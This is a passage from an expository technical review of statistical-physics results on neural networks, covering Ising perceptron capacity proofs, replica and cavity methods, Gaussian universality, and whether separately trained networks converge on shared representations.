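The applications meet the three requirements to different degrees:

| Application | Scale | Coarse-graining | Fixed point | Numerical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machines | Layer | Suggested by patches in trained networks | Critical temperature, but the flow runs toward it | Weights disagree with the RG |
| Signals in untrained networks | Depth | None | Inputs become identical | Exponents agree with known classes |
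| Power-law data | Mode number | Removes the highest modes | Gaussian process | Errors agree in simulations |
| Grokking | Position in a constructed line | Merges pairs of units | Assumed | Exponents agree within 10 percent |

The Boltzmann-machine mapping relabels a known model and yields no numerical predictions of its own. Comparisons of trained machines with the RG gave evidence against a close match. The work on signal propagation has the firmest universality classes, although they come from physics and were not derived by coarse-graining a network. The theory for power-law data meets all three requirements, but its leading exponents were largely known, so its corrections are the main test. The grokking exponents could also have been proved wrong, and the result for ν is a partial success. The other four exponents need a repeat test in which researchers fix the merging convention and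 the fitting ranges in advance.

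## Which statistical-physics predictions have been proved

Besides renormalization, physicists have applied the replica method and the cavity method to neural networks, both of which average over random data. Neither method is rigorous, but mathematicians have proved many of their predictions for simple learning models. In 2026 they completed the proof of a famous prediction of how many random patterns a unit with binary weights can store. Most of the recent results about deep networks that learn features have been derived but not yet proved.

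### Storing random patterns in one unit

A perceptron is a single unit with N weights w that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, where x is the input. Suppose it is given M random patterns, each with a random label of +1 or −1. Multiplying each pattern by its label gives vectors g₁, …, g_M, and the weights fit every pattern if all the products w·gᵢ are positive. The capacity is the largest ratio M/N at which such weights typically exist.

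If the weights can be any real numbers, the capacity is 2. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the chance of fitting M patterns with N weights equals the chance that M − 1 fair coin flips give at most N − 1 heads. This chance is exactly one half at M = 2N. With 1,000 weights, the chance is about 99 percent for 1,900 patterns and 1.5 percent for 2,100. The distribution of the patterns hardly matters, as long as the answers are fair coin flips and no N patterns are linearly dependent.

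Restricting the weights to +1 and −1 makes the problem much harder. There are 2^N possible settings, and each pattern rules out half of them on average, so the average number of solutions is 2^(N−M). The capacity therefore can't exceed 1. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, the average is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but a typical set of patterns has no solution at all. The average is so large because a few unusual sets have an enormous number of solutions.

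### The replica method

Physicists avoid this problem by averaging the logarithm of the number of solutions, Z, which rare sets of patterns affect much less. (They usually allow errors at a small penalty, so that Z is never zero.) Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, but averages of powers are often manageable. The replica method connects the two with an identity that recent papers such as *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) still use:

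E[log Z] = lim (E[Zⁿ] − 1)/n as n → 0.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Take n to be a whole number, so that Zⁿ counts the solutions for n copies of the unit facing the same patterns. Averaging over the patterns links the copies, and the result depends only on their overlaps. The overlap of two copies is the average product of their matching weights.
2. For large N, keep only the overlaps that contribute most.
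3. Guess how the overlaps are arranged. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, gives every pair of copies the same overlap q.
4. The resulting formula contains n as an ordinary number, so let n shrink to zero.

For example, if log Z is normal with mean μ and variance s², then E[Zⁿ] = exp(nμ + n²s²/2). The slope of this function at n = 0 is μ, which is the correct value of E[log Z], whereas log E[Z] is μ + s²/2.

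The last step has no general justification, because a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values between them. Adding sin(πn) to E[Zⁿ] would leave every whole-number value unchanged but raise the slope at zero by π. The method also takes N to infinity before n reaches zero, although the identity requires the opposite order.

The guess about overlaps can fail too. In 1975, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick applied replica symmetry to a model of a spin glass and found a negative entropy at low temperature, which would mean fewer than one available state. Giorgio Parisi corrected the calculation a few years later by arranging the overlaps in a hierarchy, and Michel Talagrand proved Parisi's formula in 2006. In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida's replica-symmetric calculation similarly gave the binary perceptron a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27, although the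 capacity cannot exceed 1.

### From a 1989 prediction to a proof

Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard corrected this value in 1989 by finding the ratio at which the typical number of solutions falls to one. If α is M/N, the logarithm of that number, divided by N, is

E[log 2cosh(√ψ Z)] + α E[log Φ(Z√(q/(1 − q)))] − ψ(1 − q)/2.

In this formula, Z is a standard normal variable, Φ(x) is the probability that Z is below x, q is the overlap of two typical solutions, and ψ measures how strongly the patterns push on each weight. The formula is evaluated at the q and ψ where its derivatives with respect to both are zero. At the threshold, q is about 0.564, so two typical solutions agree on 78 percent of their weights, and ψ is about 2.576. The first and last terms then sum to 0.905 and the average in the middle term is −1.087, so the total is zero at α = 0.905/1.087, or about 0.833.

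Proving this took 37 years. In the late 1990s, Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and separately Talagrand, established only that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1. Jian Ding and Nike Sun, in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), showed that below 0.833 solutions exist with a probability that does not vanish as N grows. Their argument is based on the inequality

P(Z > 0) ≥ E[Z]²/E[Z²].

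This inequality is useless when applied directly because rare sets of patterns inflate E[Z²]. Ding and Sun therefore counted only solutions near a point that an iterative algorithm finds from the patterns. Changji Xu proved in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) that, for patterns of random signs, the chance that a solution exists drops abruptly at a threshold. Shuta Nakajima and Sun later extended this result to other patterns, which showed that solutions almost certainly exist below the threshold. Huang gave the matching upper bound in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024).

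Both bounds depended on unproved numerical conditions. Ding and Sun needed a function of one variable to stay negative except at two points, and Huang needed a function of two variables to stay at or below zero on an infinite plane. Shmalo (2026) verified both conditions by computer in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. A change of coordinates compressed the infinite plane into a bounded region that the computer could cover. Some constants in an early version of Ding and Sun's paper failed the check, so Shmalo corrected that part of the argument.

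The proof places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. This value is universal across patterns whose entries are normal variables, random signs or any other independent draws with mean 0, variance 1 and sufficiently light tails. The capacity does depend on which weights are allowed, and rises to 2 if they can be any real numbers.

### The cavity method

The cavity method avoids fractional copies by comparing a system of N parts with one of N + 1. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, illustrate it with N variables that influence one another through symmetric random couplings of size 1/√N. With 10,000 variables, a coupling is about 0.01. When a new variable joins, two things act on it:

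- **Noise.** The 10,000 old variables each contribute a random term of about 0.01. Most of these cancel, leaving a normal variable of order 1.
- **Feedback.** The new variable shifts each old one by about 0.01, and each shift returns through the same coupling as about 0.0001. These effects have the same sign on average, so 10,000 of them add up to order 1.

The new variable has the same statistics as the old ones, so its response to a push must equal the average response that produces the feedback. For slow exponential pushes at rate s, the response R satisfies R = 1/(s − R). Solving for R shows that the eigenvalue distribution of the coupling matrix is a semicircle between −2 and 2, a result mathematicians proved long ago. The general method isn't a proof because it assumes averages over the old variables stop fluctuating as N grows.

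A cavity calculation for the perceptron adds one weight and α patterns at a time. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) used this approach in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* to recover Krauth and Mézard's formula, along with versions in which the overlaps form a hierarchy.

### Following a whole training run

Dynamical mean-field theory extends the cavity method to every step of training. The noise on a typical variable is now correlated over time, and the feedback on that variable depends on the variable's own past. Two functions summarize the system: the correlation C(t, t′) between its states at two times, and the response R(t, t′) at time t to a push at time t′. Bordelon and Pehlevan use these functions to calculate training and test loss for linear regression, random features and deep linear networks whose features change. In the last case, the amount of data,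 the input dimension and the width all grow in proportion.

Michael Celentano, Chen Cheng and Andrea Montanari proved such equations in 2021 for gradient-based training of simple models on random data. Cédric Gerbelot and co-authors did the same for several stochastic versions of gradient descent in 2022. These theorems hold for a fixed training time as the dimension grows, and only for networks with a fixed number of hidden units. The infinite-width theorems from tensor programs apply instead when the width grows and the amount of data stays fixed.

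### Proofs for other learning problems

Jean Barbier and co-authors proved the replica formula in 2019 for generalized linear models, in which the output is a possibly noisy function of a single weighted sum w·x. The theorem gives the lowest error any method could achieve with random inputs. For example, if a perceptron with N hidden weights, each ±1, generates the outputs, about 1.25N examples determine the weights, although the standard message-passing algorithm needs about 1.49N. Replica symmetry is easier to justify here because the learner knows how the hidden weights were drawn, which makes those weights statistically indistinguishable from a random guess consistent with the data.

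Mathematicians have no such help with the perceptron with random answers, and until recently they had formulas only in special cases. Talagrand, and later Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*, treated small numbers of patterns. In September 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to prove formulas for the average logarithm of Z at any ratio of patterns to weights and any penalty for errors, with both binary and real weights. It published them the next month with the results announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Franchini and colleagues found that their cavity calculation gives the same expression as OpenAI's formula for binary weights.

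Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, explain why such formulas exist. They introduce a time t that gradually turns independent normal variables into the weighted sums of the real model. The quantity of interest, u, then obeys an equation of the form

∂u/∂t = ∇₁u · ∇₂u,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to one group of variables for the weights and another for the patterns. The equation has an explicit solution if the starting function is convex in one of the groups. The part for the weights is convex whatever reward the model assigns to each pattern, so the same argument should work for every reward function. Chen and Mourrat prove this for one class of perceptrons and mark several of their more general formulas as predictions.

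A further proof concerns how much log Z varies from one set of patterns to another. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Free energy fluctuations of symmetric perceptron models up to and including criticality*, studied perceptrons in which changing the sign of w·g makes no difference. For sufficiently few patterns, log Z is approximately normal, with variance

σ² = −½ log(1 − θ), where θ = α(s − 1)².

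The rule for scoring patterns affects the result only through s, the average of x² after weighting a normal variable x by its score. At the critical point θ = 1, the variance is (log N)/6, as in Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's spin glass, or about 1.5 for N = 10,000 weights. The proof covers binary and real weights. Du and colleagues designed the overall argument and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to prove some of its technical estimates.

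Less has been proved about Bayesian networks, which average over all weights in proportion to how well they fit the data, when width grows with the amount of data. Boris Hanin and Alexander Zlokapa proved exact formulas for deep linear networks in 2023. In these formulas, the effective depth is the number of layers times the number of examples, divided by the width, so 10 layers of width 10,000 trained on 5,000 examples have an effective depth of 5. For one hidden layer of units that square their inputs, Yizhou Xu and co-authors proved a formula in 2025 that physicists had derived the year before. Barbier and co-authors published a theory of deep nonlinear networks in 2025, but it relies on the replica method.

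Many other new results have also been derived but not proved. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) uses the replica method twice, once for an average over weights and once for the Hessian. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) also assumes replica symmetry. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) presents a formula for training on hard examples as a theorem, but its proof depends on the replica method, which is not rigorous.

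### Replacing data with Gaussian noise

Most of these calculations assume normally distributed inputs, and Gaussian universality is the main reason to think they might apply more widely. Under this principle, replacing a model's inputs or features with normal variables that have the same mean and covariance leaves its training and test error unchanged in the limit. Sebastian Goldt and co-authors developed the idea for shallow networks in 2020. Hong Hu and Yue Lu proved a version for random features the same year, and Montanari and Basil Saeed proved a more general one in 2022.

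In Hu and Lu's setting, a layer of fixed random weights computes features φ(w·x) from normal inputs x, and training adjusts only the output weights. For an odd activation function such as an S-shaped curve, each feature can be replaced with

μ₁(w·x) + μ₂ξ,

where ξ is independent noise with variance 1. Take φ(z) = 2Φ(z) − 1, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If w·x is a standard normal variable, the feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and has variance 1/3. The linear part accounts for 1/π, or 0.318, and the remaining 0.015 acts as noise. The nonlinearity therefore helps with nothing but a linear function of the inputs.

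The replacement works because the loss depends on the features only through a weighted sum. When many features contribute comparably, the central limit theorem makes this sum approximately normal, and an exchange of examples one at a time shows that the error stays the same. The theorems have these main conditions:

- The numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.
- The features are fixed before training, or at least independent of the examples used to fit the final weights.
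- The weighted sum is close to normal for every set of weights that training might plausibly choose.
- For test error, the loss must also satisfy further conditions, such as having a single well-defined minimum.

Liao and Mahoney define this kind of equivalence relative to a chosen numerical quantity. Two models are equivalent for that quantity if the difference between its values in the two models goes to zero as the models grow.

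### Why covariance is not enough

Gaussian universality can fail even for a linear classifier. Xiaoyi Mai and Zhenyu Liao showed this in 2025 for mixture data in which each class has its own mean and a few directions carry information about the class. A good classifier puts a large weight on those directions, so its weighted sum no longer averages over many small contributions, and the sum's distribution depends on the shape of the noise along those directions.

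Suppose two classes have means of +1.5 and −1.5 along one direction, with noise of variance 1. A classifier that uses the sign along this direction errs 6.7 percent of the time if the noise is normal, but never if the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, even though the class means and covariances are the same in both cases. Mai and Liao identified conditions under which universality holds, and these conditions depend on the loss function.

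Feature learning creates the same difficulty because it turns weights toward particular directions in the data. In 2022, Jimmy Ba and co-authors showed that a Gaussian replacement still gives the right error after one small training step on the hidden layer. With a large enough step, the network can learn part of a nonlinear target and the replacement fails.

A theorem that depends only on covariance also leaves out any structure involving three or more variables. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent random signs, and let x₃ = x₁x₂. Every pair is uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is the same as that of three independent random signs. A network can learn to predict x₃ perfectly from x₁ and x₂, but after the Gaussian replacement x₃ is independent of both, so they no longer help predict it.

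Photographs contain a lot of such structure. An edge is a sharp change shared by many pixels, while a random image with the same covariance looks like a blurry cloud. In 2022, Alessandro Ingrosso and Goldt trained fully connected networks to distinguish two types of synthetic image, and the hidden units came to respond to small, localized patches. When they replaced the images with Gaussian ones of the same covariance, these features did not appear. Gaussian universality therefore applies mainly to the error of models with fixed features, and is little help in predicting which features a network would learn from real data.

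### A spin glass in place of a loss surface

A physics result can also be correct but apply to the wrong model. In 2015, Anna Choromanska and co-authors argued that the loss surface of a large ReLU network resembles the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose minima mathematicians had already counted. In that spin glass, nearly all local minima have energies close to the lowest possible, and the chance of getting stuck in a much worse minimum shrinks exponentially with size. This offered an explanation for why gradient descent finds good solutions.

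The comparison starts from an exact formula in which a ReLU network's output is a sum over paths from input to output, and each active path contributes its input times the weights along it. Choromanska and co-authors then assumed that every path has its own independent normal input and that an independent coin flip determines whether it is active. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units has about 51 million paths to each output. But for any one image, these paths share 784 inputs and the on-off states of 512 units, so they are very far from independent.

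Choromanska and two co-authors acknowledged that some of the assumptions were unrealistic, and posed removing them as an open problem. In their experiments, larger networks reached more consistent losses, but many other theories would predict this. The spin-glass model also treats the data as pure noise, so it can't explain why networks train differently on real and random labels.

### Hard problems that turned out to be easy

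Physicists also predict which learning problems are too hard for any practical algorithm. They often base these predictions on where message passing fails, since it is the best method known for many random problems. This approach gives the wrong answer for phase retrieval, where the task is to recover d hidden weights w from random inputs x and the absolute values y = |w·x|. Message passing needs about 1.13d noiseless examples, but Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna showed in 2021 that another algorithm succeeds with d + 1.

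Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy some relation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0. Multiplying it by w gives

λ₁s₁y₁ + … + λ_(d+1)s_(d+1)y_(d+1) = 0,

where each s is the unknown sign of w·x. Every λ and y is known, so the problem is to find whole numbers s that make the sum vanish. A lattice algorithm from 1982 can do this efficiently if the measurements have enough digits, and ordinary linear equations then give w. The next year, Zadik, Song and co-authors solved a clustering problem in a similar way, although other evidence had suggested that no efficient algorithm could do so.

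These methods work only when the noise is exponentially small, so the predictions of hardness may still be right for realistic data. But the predictions were too broad as claims about all efficient algorithms.

### Does proof matter?

Simon and colleagues, who value accurate predictions above rigorous guarantees, want experiments to test every major development. The history of the perceptron partly supports them. Krauth and Mézard's 1989 value was correct, and waiting for a proof would have delayed its use by 37 years. A proof would not have helped the spin-glass model of loss surfaces, because the theorems about spin glasses were sound but were wrongly applied to networks. Only measurements on real networks can expose that kind of mistake.

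But the same replica method had given a capacity of 1.27 a year earlier. Gardner and Derrida could tell that this was wrong because a simple counting argument shows that the capacity cannot exceed 1. Such a check is rarely available for theories of deep networks, so researchers have to rely on simulations instead, and a theory can match simulations at a few sizes but still be wrong at larger ones.

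Proofs also make conditions explicit. The theorems on Gaussian universality require a weighted sum to be nearly normal, so Gaussian predictions may fail when a network concentrates on a few directions. Agreement between a Gaussian formula and one dataset would not reveal this limitation.

Experiments are weakest as evidence for predictions that something is impossible. An experiment can confirm a predicted learning curve, but for an impossibility claim it can only show that the algorithms tried so far have failed. Message passing failed at phase retrieval with d + 1 examples exactly as the theory predicted, but a lattice algorithm solved the problem.

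## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

Separately trained networks often agree on which inputs are similar, but much less on how far apart those inputs are. Networks can agree on these similarities while using different features, and they can compute the same answers even when their features differ. Mathematicians have proved full agreement only for simplified networks or under strong assumptions about the data.

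### Comparing networks whose coordinates differ

The units of two networks have no natural correspondence. Unit 5 in one network may do the work of unit 900 in another, or of a hundred units together. Researchers therefore run the same inputs through both networks, record a hidden vector for each input, and compare relations among the vectors. They use three main methods:

- Kernel alignment starts from the dot products of all pairs of vectors in each network, after subtracting the average vector. If K and L are the two tables of dot products, the most common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is Σ K(i, j)L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)²). It equals 1 when the tables are proportional, and rotating either network's vectors doesn't change it.
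- Nearest-neighbor overlap lists the k closest inputs to each input in both networks and measures what share of the two lists coincides.
- Model stitching feeds the early layers of one network into the later layers of another through a newly trained linear layer, and tests how well the combination performs.

CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap can disagree almost completely. Suppose a network represents eight inputs, A to H, by the single numbers 0, 1, 3, 4, 100, 101, 103 and 104. A second network uses the same numbers but swaps those for B and C, and those for F and G. The CKA between the two networks, which for single numbers is the squared correlation, is 0.999. But every input has a new nearest neighbor, so the overlap for k = 1 is 0.

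Two networks can also have high nearest-neighbor overlap but low CKA. For example, one network might map four close pairs of inputs to points near 0, 100, 200 and 300, while another maps the same pairs to points near 100, 300, 0 and 200. Every input keeps its nearest neighbor, so the overlap is 1, but CKA is almost 0.

Stitching is less sensitive to geometry than CKA. Stretching one network's activations tenfold along one direction can change CKA a lot, but the stitching layer shrinks that direction again. A successful stitch shows that one network's hidden layer contains the information the other network uses, in a form that a linear layer can convert.

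### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, because the paper treats images and text as shadows of the same world. Some of their evidence came from earlier stitching experiments. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined parts of image networks trained on different photograph collections and found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

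Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors the two models shared. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbors with the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten, compared with 0.1 shared neighbors expected by chance. They left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

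Their mathematical argument concerns contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs. For some versions of this method, the best representation makes the dot product of two vectors equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If a and b occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities would be the same for images and captions, so an image network and a text network would have the same kernel.

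Real captions omit most of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the argument doesn't strictly hold in that case. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, add that vectors with a few thousand entries may be too small to reproduce the co-occurrences of billions of items. They also question how the argument applies to language models, which usually learn by predicting text.

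### The Aristotelian reanalysis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, which raises the similarity score CKA (centered kernel alignment). For random vectors with d independent normal entries, CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated networks of width 1,024 would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. On the same inputs, the chance overlap between the two networks' sets of ten nearest neighbors is about 0.01 at any width.

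The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances for a high score, and deeper models give more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
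2. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat many times, and find the threshold τ that only 5 percent of the scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, while a perfect score remains 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the 1,024 images and captions from the original study. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's ability:

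| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Identity of the ten nearest inputs | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Dot products between near neighbors | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

Two other global measures, SVCCA and the RV coefficient, also lost their apparent upward trend, but cycle-kNN, another neighbor-based measure, kept it. The result was similar for video and text if the video model was large enough. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models shared neighbors but not the distances to them.

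Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighborhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with identical geometry must also have identical neighbors. They caution that similarity scores have no natural scale, so the calibrated values support convergence but don't prove it.

### How fine the agreement is

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast is between relations and distances, not local and global structure. The paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, as a global counterpart to nearest neighbors. After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared more links than chance predicts, and more capable models generally shared more.

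They then gave less weight to shared neighbors or links whose lengths differed. When a 10 percent difference in length cut a link's weight by about 60 percent, the average score fell to 39 percent of its original value for neighbors and 35 percent for trees. The advantage of more capable models also faded as the penalty for differing lengths increased.

The tree is a less global measure than it appears, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the earlier example with four pairs, the two trees share four of their seven links, even though the networks arrange the pairs quite differently. This may partly explain why the tree and neighbor scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across model pairs.

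The measured agreement also depends on the size of the dataset. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbors are about 1 percent of the collection, and a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles to match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. When the number of neighbors grew with the collection, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but not on which items within a category are most alike.

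Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with long captions. Agreement between the two kinds of model was 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between vision models when measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), but only 51 to 58 percent when measured by the rank order of all distances. CKA depends mostly on a few strong directions, three of which carried 80 percent of its weight.

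Koepke and colleagues also report that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend when their ability is measured with reasoning tests. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues find that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative. Both teams find less agreement between vision and language than within either. Better captions may restore the trend without closing that gap, since the benefit of longer captions leveled off at 100 to 250 words in the ImageNet experiments.

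### Shared concepts

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why separately trained networks agree on which objects are close together but not on the exact distances between them. In their model, each object has a short list of attributes, such as "red" or "has wheels", and a network represents the object by adding up one direction per attribute. Objects that share many attributes end up close together in every good network. The exact distances vary because the strengths and directions given to the attributes differ from network to network.

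To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. For most pairs of models, neighbors overlapped more with these sparse descriptions than with the original vectors, especially between image and text models. Language models also matched text-embedding models more closely on common words than on rare ones. The mismatch was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, which is the pattern that estimation error from limited data would produce.

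Separately trained networks can also be similar in how their hidden vectors affect outputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. The directions in language and vision models mostly matched after a single rotation. Adding a word's rotated direction to part of an image's representation changed which object a vision–language model reported there.

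A good translation between two networks' representations doesn't guarantee that their individual concepts match. If one network has separate features for dogs and cats and another represents their sum and difference, a linear layer can translate perfectly between them, but no feature in one network matches a feature in the other. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found that training sparse autoencoders for either good translation or matching concepts did not reliably produce the other.

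### Three kinds of proof

The simplest proof applies to networks with random features. The kernel of such a layer is an average over its units, so by the law of large numbers, two layers with the same distribution of weights approach the same kernel as they get wider. At a width of 10,000, the value of 0.16 calculated earlier for ReLU units and perpendicular inputs typically varies by about 0.005. The kernels agree even though neither network has learned anything and the units in one layer need not have counterparts in the other. Untrained networks are therefore an important control. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

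Identifiability theorems instead assume that a few hidden variables generate the data. In 2021, Roland Zimmermann and co-authors proved that the best solution to a contrastive task recovers these variables up to a rotation. They assumed that the variables are spread evenly over a sphere, that related examples follow a particular bell-shaped distribution around each other, and that different values of the variables always produce different observations. Any two networks that reach the best solution therefore learn the same features up to a rotation. Simon and colleagues cite similar theorems for supervised and unsupervised learning.

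Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the hidden variables are two independent normal variables, rotating them gives another pair with exactly the same distribution, so no method can recover the original pair from unlabeled data alone. The theorems apply to the best possible solution, which training may not find.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies deep linear networks placed between fixed, invertible linear layers. Many weight settings fit the data equally well, and most give different representations. Stochastic gradient descent slightly favors settings where the gradients of individual examples are small.

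One example is a network that has two weights, v and w, and computes vwx from an input x. The target is x plus random noise, so any weights with vw = 1 fit equally well. This preference favors equal weights because the average squared gradient is proportional to v² + w², which is 100.01 when the weights are 10 and 0.1 but only 2 when both are 1.

In larger networks, this preference leaves only one solution, apart from rotations and scaling. Ziyin and Chuang proved that every hidden layer of one network then matches every hidden layer of the other, even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. The theorem concerns the minimum of the loss plus a small penalty on gradients, and does not prove that training reaches it. It has several other limits:

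- The noise in the labels must be independent of the inputs.
- The inputs of the two networks must contain the same information, related by an invertible linear map.
- Weight decay breaks the perfect match, and so does training with infinitesimal steps, which preserves a trace of the initial weights.
- Transforming the labels of one network also breaks it, as does stopping at a saddle point.
- The match may require more sharpness than the edge of stability allows.

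Language models commonly train with weight decay, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the similarities between them. Bangachev and colleagues also object that a network whose layers all hold the same representation makes no real use of depth. Ziyin and Chuang attribute progressive sharpening to the same preference, but it can't be the only cause. Cohen and co-authors observed sharpening when training on the full dataset with almost infinitesimal steps, where the preference vanishes.

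### Different circuits for the same task

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out the algorithm inside them. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda did this in 2023 for group operations, such as adding numbers on a clock or combining rearrangements of five objects. They concluded that the networks used the same general method. Each network turned the two inputs into matrices, multiplied them, and compared the product with every possible answer. Each group has a known list of suitable matrices, and networks that started from different random weights used different ones from that list.

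For addition modulo a prime p, the matrices are rotations. The network places the number a at the angle 2πka/p on a circle, where the frequency k is a whole number. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and one network that Nanda and co-authors had analyzed earlier used five of them. Two networks that each picked five at random would share fewer than one on average.

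Two of these networks can use the same algorithm and give the same answers, yet have a CKA of 0 between their representations of the numbers. This happens when they place the numbers exactly on circles and share no frequency.

Networks trained separately on the same task can also learn different algorithms. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and co-authors described two that networks learn for modular addition, which they named Clock and Pizza. Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to add their angles. Pizza uses the line through the center and the midpoint of the two positions. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 0 + 4 both have midpoints in the direction of 2, so both give 4. The pair 11 and 5 also adds up to 4, but its midpoint is at the center and gives no direction. Pizza networks combine several frequencies to handle such pairs. Modest changes to a network's width or its use of attention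 could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks used both.

Researchers disagree even about the general method the networks use. Dashiell Stander and co-authors studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five and six objects, and described a different algorithm, based on dividing the rearrangements into subsets called cosets.

### Neural collapse and diffusion models

One of the clearest regularities, neural collapse, appears close to a network's output. Vardan Papyan and co-authors reported in 2020 that the last hidden layer of a classifier gathers the training examples of each class around a single point. With C equally common classes, these points are equally far apart, and the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1) once their average is subtracted, or about −0.11 for ten classes. Simon and colleagues cite a later proof that this arrangement minimizes cross-entropy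 loss with a little weight decay. The proof treats the last hidden layer's vectors as free variables.

The labels alone determine this geometry, so two fully collapsed classifiers have a CKA of 1 on their training examples even if they rely on different features, like the two cow classifiers described earlier. Because the proof doesn't use the images, it predicts the same arrangement for a network that has memorized random labels. Neural collapse is therefore strong evidence that this geometry is universal, but it doesn't show that networks share features in earlier layers.

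Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which convolutional networks and transformers produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise. Agreement on individual outputs is much stronger than agreement on average loss.

The training objective explains part of the similarity between separately trained networks. Under squared error, the best denoiser outputs the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise is normal with variance σ², the best estimate from a noisy value y is tanh(y/σ²), whatever network computes it.

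But on a finite training set, the optimal solution would only reproduce training images, so networks that generate similar new images must depart from it in similar ways. In 2024, Zahra Kadkhodaie and co-authors trained networks on separate sets of face photographs. With small sets, each network reproduced its own training examples, but with 100,000 photographs per set, the networks generated nearly the same new faces from the same noise.

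### Shared data or shared training

Much of the agreement between separately trained networks seems to require shared data. Ziyin and Chuang cite an experiment in which networks trained on unrelated data showed no alignment. Networks also agree more about common words, which suggests that the agreement comes from the data, since having more examples reduces error.

Modular addition shows that networks trained on the same data can learn different features. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor modulo p turns each correct sum into another correct sum, and turns one frequency into another. The full table of sums therefore doesn't favor any frequency, and which ones a network uses depends on accidents such as its random initial weights. Photographs and text have few exact symmetries of this kind, which may be why they constrain representations more tightly.

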